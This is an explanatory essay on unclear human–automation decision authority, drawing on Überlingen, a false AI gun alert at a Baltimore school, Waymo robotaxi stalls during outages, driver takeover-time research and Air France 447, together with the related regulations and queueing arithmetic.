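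Only one controller was working, covering two workstations with different radio frequencies. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Because technicians were working on the radar system, he had no direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres and no visual conflict alert, though he did not know the alert was off. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert about the two aircraft more than two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

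Überlingen was a boundary case for most of those two minutes. The person who could see the danger could not act on it, and the Zurich controller, who had the authority, was busy with a delayed Airbus on the other screen. It became an overlap at 21:34:49, when he noticed the conflict, seven seconds before TCAS issued its advisories. The BFU believes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if he had not spoken first, so a slightly later intervention might have been harmless.

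Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory, unless doing so would be too dangerous, even if a controller gave a contrary instruction before, during or after it. Including earlier instructions would have mattered most to the Tupolev's crew, who were already descending when TCAS advised them to climb. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, from the pilots' website Code7700, notes that ICAO has since given advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO's procedures also tell controllers not to try to change the path of an aircraft whose pilot has reported an advisory.

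Aviation kept both deciders and ranked them, whereas Uber had switched one of them off. Ranking has a weakness, because people under pressure must remember it and trust it. In 2013 Swiss investigators reported on a near-collision in which one crew followed their TCAS advisories at first but then went back to the controller's instructions. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically. As a partial remedy, the BFU had proposed developing equipment that transmits advisories to the controller automatically, so that controllers know when to stop giving instructions. For the earlier part of the failure, it recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times.

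### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns. When it flags something, trained reviewers in the school system's safety department look at the image and validate or cancel the alert. Only validated alerts are supposed to go to the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for their information. The written procedure made it much clearer who decides than the aviation rules of 2002 did.

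According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert issued an alert at Kenwood at 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025. By 7:06, two safety officials from the school system and a facilitator with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first police officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

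The suspicious person was Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student with a bag of crisps. He said in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that about eight police cars pulled up and officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner published its main findings. Fifteen people had received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text that cancelled the alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff. According to the principal, the cancellation was discovered only after police had cleared the grounds.

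Nearly every step of the transfer had worked. The software raised a false alarm, which reviewers are there to catch. They took up the alert, had the authority and information to judge it, and gave the right answer within two minutes. But the outcome did not reach everyone else who might still act, a step that a plan for handing over decisions can easily omit. Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, so unlike in other cases, time was not short.

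A school system can reserve the right to validate alerts, but it can't stop anyone from calling the police, and it probably shouldn't want to. Someone who sincerely believes that a student has a gun, and cannot reach the safety office, should call. It is therefore too simple to say that the principal broke the protocol. The overlap would remain, so it was important to make the cancellation hard to miss. If the link in the first message had opened a page marked "cancelled", the principal would have seen the decision and the image together.

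The inspector general's recommendations would partly do this. They say that staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the safety office should reconsider how many people receive them. Robotaxi stalls present the opposite problem, because many requests for help reach few people. Other measures rely on people remembering what to do. The school system promised reminders in its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns directly to a senior safety or school official. The inspector general called for training twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the original in-person training had taken place as described, because the school system had no attendance logs.

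Fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to notify the police. If a principal has received an alert and heard nothing more, it is very probably a false alarm, even before a reviewer looks at it. That is a good reason to keep trying the safety office, but it is much harder to act on for someone looking at a blurred picture of what looks like a gun.

### How common is this?

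These four accidents don't show how often confusion over who should decide leads to an accident. They are known because they ended badly enough for someone to investigate, and all four come from larger collections of accidents, where authority may have been clear in the other cases. Even if half of all serious accidents with automated systems involved such confusion, 999 out of 1,000 instances of it could still end harmlessly. To calculate the rate, an investigator would need to know how often the confusion occurs on ordinary days, and hardly anyone records that.

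The available totals don't show how often similar lapses ended without harm. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Its vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the test car. These figures don't show how often an operator looked up just in time. Baltimore County has thousands of alerts on record, but the published findings don't count the cancellations that principals overlooked without calling anyone. In Zurich, the second controller had been going to rest on quiet nights for years, presumably without incident on most of them.

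Near misses are more informative, at least about whether a problem was new. When the aircraft collided over Überlingen, EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, was already preparing a safety bulletin on how pilots respond to TCAS. The bulletin, *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), describes seven events. In the first, a controller gave an avoiding instruction opposite to a TCAS advisory, so people in the field knew about this conflict before anyone died because of it. But EUROCONTROL chose the seven events to teach pilots a lesson, so they are no better as a sample than the four accidents.

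Even within a single investigation, it can be hard to establish that authority was unclear at the time. Leveson analyses a 1994 case in which American F-15 fighters shot down American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Part of it was a boundary failure, because the person who had been a key link between the Army and the Air Force had left when the mission changed, and nobody had reassigned the duties. But the written rules were clear about who should have stopped the attack. Pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to report the details to a commander aboard a radar plane, or to its crew, and get guidance. After the shootdown, witnesses gave conflicting accounts of who had held the authority to decide. Leveson thinks this may reflect real confusion, people justifying what they had done, or perhaps a little of both.

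## What happens when many vehicles ask for help at once?

The delivery robot got no answer because nobody was staffing the help line. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, did have people answering requests when a power cut hit almost a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars still stood in the road waiting for replies because too many had asked at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

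The power cut began with a fire at a substation. It affected 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of that weekend, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and takes turns. But a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its choice before it crossed. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and it believes they worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the jams.

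The best count of the stalls comes from Waymo data that officials cited at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) instead report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure more likely counts stoppages, since Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city, and a car that stalled more than once would be counted each time.

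That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, which is a lot for a check that Waymo describes as occasional. However, some cars may have been stopped by traffic rather than waiting for an answer.

Crews had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, or 62 by Waymo's count. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo has a hotline for first responders, but a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed the hotline, which delayed the people best placed to tell the company which car was blocking an ambulance.

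Waymo's assistants had the authority to confirm a crossing and could presumably have judged it with a minute to look at the pictures, but they ran out of time. A car far back in the queue kept waiting for an answer, like the robot on its traffic island. It is debatable whether a stop in a traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition.

City officials complained most about the burden on their own staff. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". The fire department's Patrick Rabbitt said firefighters who phoned Waymo to have a car moved could not always get through, and that sometimes the remote operator couldn't move the car. Both departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices directly, but Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the hearing. The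 company also declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the stalls an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo suspended service that evening, but somebody at the company could have made that single decision earlier, while the assistants were working through the same small decision again and again.

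### Why the queue grew so fast

Two months after the blackout, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes one assistant one minute, so the 70 can clear 70 requests a minute, and that a blackout produces 100 requests a minute.

backlog after 20 minutes = (100 − 70) × 20 = 600 cars

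wait for the next car = 600 ÷ 70 ≈ 8.6 minutes

The backlog in this example grows even though no assistant is slow or idle. If requests then fall to 40 a minute, the assistants still need 20 minutes to clear it.

At the hearing, Bilal Mahmood, one of the city's supervisors, objected to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines. Distance probably mattered little that night. By Waymo's figures, a signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an assistant abroad, compared with 150 for an assistant in the United States. That difference of a tenth of a second is negligible in a wait of several minutes, and the number of assistants matters far more.

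Capacity for 70 requests a minute might look like plenty on an ordinary day. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every 100 minutes on average, for unrelated reasons such as a double-parked van or a fallen branch. The centre then gets an average of 30 requests a minute, usually give or take five or six. If the requests are independent, a minute with more than 70 should come less than once in ten thousand years, and a manager could reasonably conclude that the centre has too many staff. But if the traffic lights go out in one city and 1,000 cars there each ask the same question every ten minutes, those cars alone send 100 requests a minute.

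Staffing for the average number of requests fails here because the requests are correlated, meaning they share a cause and arrive together. Even years of data from ordinary days are almost no help in predicting how many requests will arrive when that cause occurs. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the supervisors that the company could increase the number of assistants as demand rose. That helps only if the extra people start quickly. In the example, 30 more assistants from the start would prevent any backlog. If they logged on after 20 minutes, they would only keep the backlog from growing past 600.

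The calculation overstates the backlog in one respect, because a waiting car does not send new requests. The 1,000 cars each ask every ten minutes while moving, so requests become less frequent as more cars stop. Requests settle at 70 a minute, with 700 cars moving and 300 stopped. The average stop then lasts about 4.3 minutes.

So the backlog can't grow larger than the fleet, but most of the fleet can still get stuck. If conditions are so confusing that every moving car asks for help once a minute, the assistants can keep only 70 cars moving, and the other 930 are stopped in the road. A bigger fleet raises that limit, and Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars by the summer of 2026, according to Entrepreneur.

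None of this can be checked against real request rates. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes an inquiry into seven companies that run automated vehicles in the United States, including Waymo. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

A shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation either. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, offered several others, which he labelled as speculation. The power cut may have taken down the mobile networks, so that no advice could reach the cars. Or the cars may have received advice and rejected it, as Waymo's cars can do. Smith also suspected poor management of the queue, a weakness he had seen elsewhere in the industry. If a company sorts, assigns and reassigns requests badly, delays can spiral beyond what a staff shortage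 alone would cause. He also noticed in the pictures that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis.

Waymo's account of a backlog makes a complete loss of communications unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the company managed the queue well. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had since created a triage system for operational problems, which suggests that the earlier process would have benefited from one.

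The order in which assistants answer requests could matter a great deal. Suppose ten cars are lined up at a junction, and the front car's request is far back in the queue while the other nine are near the head. An assistant who answers those nine first spends nine minutes on cars that cannot move, and some of them may have to ask again later. Or suppose the last of the 600 waiting cars is blocking an ambulance. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, the ambulance waits 8.6 minutes. With triage, someone could answer that car within a minute. But triage requires knowing which car is blocking the ambulance, and a dispatcher who might have known was on hold.

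### One answer for many cars

When a single cause makes every car send the same request, a person can answer them all at once. Jain told the hearing that Waymo can now send a message to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the queue example, such a message has to remove only 30 of the 100 requests a minute to prevent a backlog. Waymo also said it had revised its response to outages, given hotline staff more training and improved its ability to add staff in a major incident, though it gave no numbers.

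The message replaces many separate decisions with one, so a mistake in it would affect every car. The four-way-stop rule doesn't apply where police officers are directing traffic, as they were at some junctions in December, so a car told to proceed more decisively still has to notice the officer. Asking a person each time doesn't guarantee safety either. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

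A fleet-wide message also works only if the cars can receive it and act on it. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stalled in Wuhan, reportedly because of a system failure. In San Francisco, by contrast, most of the stalled cars could still drive but had no answer to their requests for help. If the system itself is down, adding assistants or ordering the queue better would probably make little difference, but a default action that each car can carry out alone would help.

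China then paused new permits for robotaxis. Such a pause limits how many cars the next failure can strand, but it does not make the existing cars more reliable.

### Fireworks and floods

Waymo's next large jam in San Francisco happened in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 and did not involve dark signals. More than 100,000 people came to the city for the fireworks, and dozens of Waymo's cars stalled. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said that the cars sometimes travel in a long line and that when the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

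The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that Waymo blamed severe congestion, crowds and unplanned road closures. Waymo's explanation did not include a backlog of requests for help. Some cars drove off once the traffic cleared, but others ran out of battery while they idled and had to be towed. Waiting for help or for a gap in the traffic is therefore a default that works only while the battery lasts. A car that could have moved after ten minutes, given an answer or a clear road, may need a tow after a few hours.

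Waymo's changes after December were broader than Knight Capital's fix because they included emergency planning and training. But the most concrete change was a message with instructions for crossing junctions when a power cut has put out the traffic lights, which cannot get cars out of a car park full of people.

By November Waymo was acting earlier. Before the storm of 18 November it tracked the forecast and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), a register entry based on press reports. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but some still did. One car blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about eleven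 that morning. This evidence cannot show how many cars would have got stuck if the full fleet had been running.

When the next storm approached, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before any of its cars had stalled. It did so at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of the forecast, unusually high tides and official safety warnings, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The mayor and other officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel. Pausing service in advance is the surest way to prevent a decision vacuum in a flood, because the company decides the day before and no car has to make a decision in floodwater.

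Suspending service works only for trouble that somebody can forecast. A substation fire comes without warning, and so does an earthquake, which is what Koopman worried about after the blackout. Suspensions also leave people without a ride, a problem that will grow as more people rely on robotaxis. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith accepts restrictions during big events as a short-term measure in some situations, but notes that a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency-room technician has to get to the hospital.

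### What regulators have changed

San Francisco has little power over robotaxis because California regulates them at state level. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks. It addresses waits like the 53-minute hold. Under the text published by FindLaw, any company that runs cars with no one at the wheel must staff an emergency line that a person answers within 30 seconds. That person must have "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles on public roads and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Each car must also have a two-way voice link that connects a responder standing beside it to a remote operator within 30 seconds.

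These requirements are unusual in covering authority, capacity and time together. An official at the scene can decide where a car should go, and the company must provide someone with the knowledge and means to get it there. But calls from officials, like requests from vehicles, tend to come at the same time, so a company that wants to answer every call within 30 seconds during an earthquake needs enough staff to handle the surge.

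The law also introduces emergency geofencing. A police officer, dispatcher or other emergency official can send the company a message that identifies an area, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The company can meet this deadline without the area being clear, because a car with a flat battery, or one boxed in by other cars, may receive the instruction and stay where it is. Geofencing should be most useful for keeping more cars from arriving.

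This part of the law doesn't limit how long a car may wait for a response to its request for remote assistance. In principle, a company could answer every official's call in time while 600 of its cars waited in a queue.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has some tools for that. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. The rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather when public safety requires it. A fleet-size limit would act directly on the cap in the queue example, and the new reports could eventually replace some of the guesswork about how often cars get stuck.

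The DMV's latest action against Waymo, a ban on its cars using California's freeways from 11 November, had a different cause. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure, one of several such incursions. The DMV also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles, and a video showed a car trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic.

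After the July stalls, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He asked for proof that automated vehicles can cope with large incidents, and for the companies to be more open before, during and after major events. He also asked for a working manual override, because reports indicated that the overrides meant for public safety staff had not worked as designed on 4 July. If those reports are right, a firefighter with legal authority to move a car might still have been unable to move it.

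Federal officials have so far issued more demands than rules. In March, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to investigate remote assistance. In July, the agency published a call to action, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Its letter to developers described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, including cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from getting in responders' way (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

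### When people keep up by checking less

People with too many requests can keep the queue short by looking at each one less carefully. In the example, assistants who spent 20 seconds on a request instead of a minute would clear 210 a minute, and no car would wait long. This would be harder to notice than a queue of stalled cars, because the cars would keep moving and nobody would know how many of the confirmations were guesses. There is no evidence that Waymo's assistants did this, but Romanchuk and Bondar expect it of people who approve software written by AI agents.

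Their January 2026 paper on the "responsibility vacuum" rests on an argument about scale. Let G be the rate at which decisions need approval and H the rate at which a reviewer can properly understand them. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can study every decision. G can keep growing, because a firm can always run more agents in parallel, but H is limited by human time and attention. Beyond some threshold τ, when

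G > τH

the reviewer no longer has the minimum time needed to understand a decision. The approvals continue, but they become what Romanchuk and Bondar call "ritual review": the reviewer looks at a signal such as "all tests passed" and signs. They assume that a person must approve each decision individually, that nobody owns the results as a batch, and that the organisation values speed over depth.

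They argue that better tools or training can raise the threshold but cannot remove it. They also expect extra automatic tests to make matters worse. A passing test result is quicker to read than the code, so a busy reviewer who gets more of them will read less code and may eventually lose the habit of reading it.

Romanchuk and Bondar support all of this by argument alone. They measured no reviewers, put no value on τ, and describe their code examples as schematic. They hold that the conclusion follows from the assumptions and needs no empirical support. Part of it does follow, because if understanding a change takes some minimum time and the changes keep multiplying, eventually no one can understand them all.

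The claim of a sudden collapse is weaker. Romanchuk and Bondar write that beyond the threshold, verification "cannot be partially preserved". Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day and needs 20 minutes to understand a change, so H is 24 a day, and the agents produce 96. Spreading the time evenly gives each change five minutes, which may well be useless. But the reviewer could study the 24 riskiest changes properly and approve the other 72 without studying them. Only those 72 would fall into a responsibility vacuum, and as the number of changes grew, the proportion with a real review would shrink gradually. Pressure for speed might discourage reviewers from working this way, but it doesn't rule it out. Automatic tests could also have the reverse effect, if they catch the trivial errors and leave people more time for the difficult ones.

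Romanchuk and Bondar give organisations three options, and Waymo has used versions of all of them. A firm can limit the number of decisions, as Waymo did when it reduced its fleet before the storm. It can make someone responsible for decisions in bulk, which is roughly what a fleet-wide outage message does. Or it can let the system act alone and accept liability for the results, as when a car crosses a dark junction without asking for confirmation. Romanchuk and Bondar think the last option only makes the vacuum official, because there is still no person who understands the individual decision. Their view is too strict for a dark traffic signal. If engineers chose the four-way-stop rule for that situation and the car can apply it correctly, the engineers have already made the decision, and a hurried confirmation from an assistant adds little.

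A software firm could measure whether approval turns into ritual, and how abruptly. It could plant known faults in the changes its agents submit, vary the number of changes each reviewer gets in a day, and count the faults that get through.

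## Can the person named as the fallback take over in time?

Waymo's assistants fell behind because too many cars requested help at once. Even a driver in a partly automated car, who should be the best-placed human fallback because they have only that car to look after and can see the road, may respond too late. They may be reading when the request comes, and on a motorway the car travels a long way in the time it takes to put down a newspaper.

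### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment the car asks for help, or a hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45.

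The standard deviation measures variation among the averages rather than among individual drivers, so it doesn't show that nearly everyone takes over within six seconds.

Some experiments changed one condition and held the rest constant, which gives a better idea of what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
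| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Alert the driver can hear or feel, instead of only see (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment, drivers who got a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average. They could presumably have acted sooner, but people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first. A slow takeover can therefore be a good one, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a short average should not necessarily be the goal.

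Several studies found that drivers with little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Before acting, a driver has to notice the alert, work out what it means, choose a response, and get hands and feet to the controls. Some researchers time the first glance, the return of the eyes to the road, the hands reaching the wheel, and the intervention itself, but none of these measurements shows when the driver understood the scene.

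Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews that estimated how much time a driver needs to take over well. According to a 2015 review of 11 studies, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. Ten seconds seems adequate, according to a 2017 review of 17 studies. Both figures are rough, but they are about three times the average time drivers took to act.

Even ten seconds may not be enough for the slowest drivers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to take control when nothing was wrong, as they might before a motorway exit, while they either watched the system or read a newspaper. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. The car would have covered about 60 metres in the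 shorter time and 800 in the longer. Those reading were slower, and their times varied more. Stanton wants designers to allow for the whole range of times instead of the mean or median.

These figures probably overstate how long people would need in an emergency, since nobody had a reason to hurry. In other ways the experiments make drivers seem quicker to respond than they would be on the road. Eriksson and Stanton's participants got a request every 30 to 45 seconds, whereas a real driver might go hours without one. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, and the average excluded drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may depend on extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot establish how much time is safe.

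### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets minimum requirements for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version raised the limit to 130 km/h.

When the system needs the driver back, it issues a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally ends with the car at a standstill. At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres a second, so the distances are:

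distance in 10 seconds = 36.1 × 10 = 361 metres

braking distance at 4 m/s² = 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

Under the regulation, manufacturers must aim for braking no harder than 4 m/s² during this manoeuvre, except in special cases. The sequence below assumes that the car keeps its speed until the manoeuvre and starts to brake as early as the rules normally allow.

| Time after the demand | Distance covered | What happens |
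|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | The system asks the driver to take over, keeps driving, and turns off any film or game on the car's own displays |
| 4 seconds at the latest | 144 metres | The warning becomes stronger |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 361 metres | The car starts the manoeuvre and switches on its hazard lights |
| About 19 seconds | 524 metres | The car stops |

A driver as slow as the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would take control almost seven seconds after the car had stopped. The slowest driver in the experiment would probably have moved faster if the warning had grown more insistent, but the regulation doesn't depend on that. The system has to keep driving while it waits for the driver, and if a collision becomes imminent it must brake as hard as necessary. For a limit known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must request a takeover early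 enough to stop before getting there, which in this example means at least 524 metres away.

Other limits come with less notice. If the lane markings disappear 200 metres ahead, the car gets there in five and a half seconds, before the driver's ten seconds are up. The system can slow down in the meantime, but it is still responsible for driving through the stretch that prompted its takeover request.

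The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also look for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two signs have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car must give a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue the demand. Under these rules, the car could drive on for up to 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds, or about two kilometres, after the driver falls asleep before it starts to stop. A camera that detected closed eyes could shorten that considerably.

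This arrangement is much better than the delivery robot's unanswered help line. The default action covers a driver who is asleep, confused or slow, but it does not help if the software fails to recognise the situation. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the system may begin the manoeuvre at once. The regulation allows for the system being unable to meet all the requirements, in which case it should aim to hand control back safely. The driver may then have to act within a few seconds.

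In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Some of the systems they cover still rely on a "fallback user" to take control. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the technology company Autocrypt, such a system must check that this person is ready before transferring control and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds.

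The details remain unsettled. On 1 October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for changes, which are listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. They objected that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated shutdown begins. They want the text to say that an early notice to the driver does not count as the start, and to set a method for transferring control. A manufacturer that counted ten seconds from the early notice would give the driver less time than one that counted from the start of the shutdown.

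### Is the driver still paying attention?

Takeover time depends partly on what the driver was doing before the request, which depends on how much the driver trusts the car. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study which found that the more people trusted an automated driving system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the situation to regain control. Respondents generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take control if something went wrong.

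The study measured intentions rather than actual takeovers, and a non-significant result does not rule out an effect. Still, it gives little reason to expect that telling drivers they are responsible will keep them ready. Trust also creates a problem for manufacturers, because as a system improves, drivers have better grounds for trusting it and fewer chances to practise taking over. The rare request to take over may then reach a less prepared driver.

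Drivers also decide for themselves when the car is likely to need them. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American owners of partly automated cars, 12 of whom owned Teslas. One avoided using the system in crowded tourist areas. Another said his car swerved round a deer but drove straight through large boxes and potholes. One thought the software failed when too much was going on, while another thought it failed on empty roads because too little was going on.

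Such theories can help even when the explanation is wrong. In the meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate a takeover request took over about half a second sooner. But an owner who believes the car handles quiet roads well may look away on a quiet stretch where it doesn't.

A car can also fail without alerting the driver. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, with 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator in Delft. The car overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 km/h, and in each automated trial it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The driver had to steer away and could not use the brake.

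The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel, so the driver could continuously correct the software. In traded control, the software steered until the driver pushed hard enough to switch it off, and it switched back on after the driver relaxed. Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster under shared control and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist. This fits the idea that drivers have less to take over if they have been helping to steer all along.

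George and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that drivers with slower reactions gave somewhat higher ratings for having enough control. Asking people whether they feel in control is therefore a poor substitute for timing their reactions.

This result calls for some caution. The researchers identified reactions differently in the two modes, which might explain part of the gap. They had also told the drivers that the system could cause collisions, and each driver faced eight failures in about 15 minutes. George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary evidence for their method of measuring human control, not as general facts about drivers.

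### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard when the autopilot suddenly handed over to two pilots who were awake and in their seats. They were professionals, whereas most drivers may simply lack training. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what the crew did.

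At 2:10:05 UTC, about eight minutes after the captain had left for his rest, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The copilot in the right seat took the controls almost at once and said so, which was a very good response by the usual measure of takeover time.

He then pulled the nose up much too far, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. It had needed only gentle corrections, mostly to keep the wings level, because its flight controls would have held it close to level flight. Within about ten seconds both copilots had noticed that something was wrong with the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure that covers this. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a second, longer stall warning began, which the crew never mentioned. The wings lost their lift, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing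 everyone on board.

The cockpit displays and alarms did little to help the pilots understand the problem. Messages appeared in quick succession on a screen, but none identified the faulty speed readings. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds. A brief first stall warning had sounded a few seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Crews in similar incidents had tended to think such warnings were false, so the BEA believed that other crews might also have failed to react to the first one.

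It was only partly clear who was in charge. While the second copilot was resting, the captain had implicitly chosen the copilot in the right seat as his replacement by asking about his licence. The second copilot, who was much more experienced and held a management post at the airline, then joined the first. He gradually asserted his seniority and quickly took the lead once the autopilot disconnected, although nobody had formally given him command. He noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague to descend. His colleague agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. About a minute later the second copilot briefly took the controls, and his colleague immediately took them back.

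The BEA concluded that the captain's departure increased the stress on the copilot he left in charge and that airlines should train copilots to stand in for a captain. But its findings don't support blaming the crash on the unclear roles. It found no shortcoming in how the captain passed on information that would have changed what followed. Even a formally appointed commander would have needed to recognise the stall.

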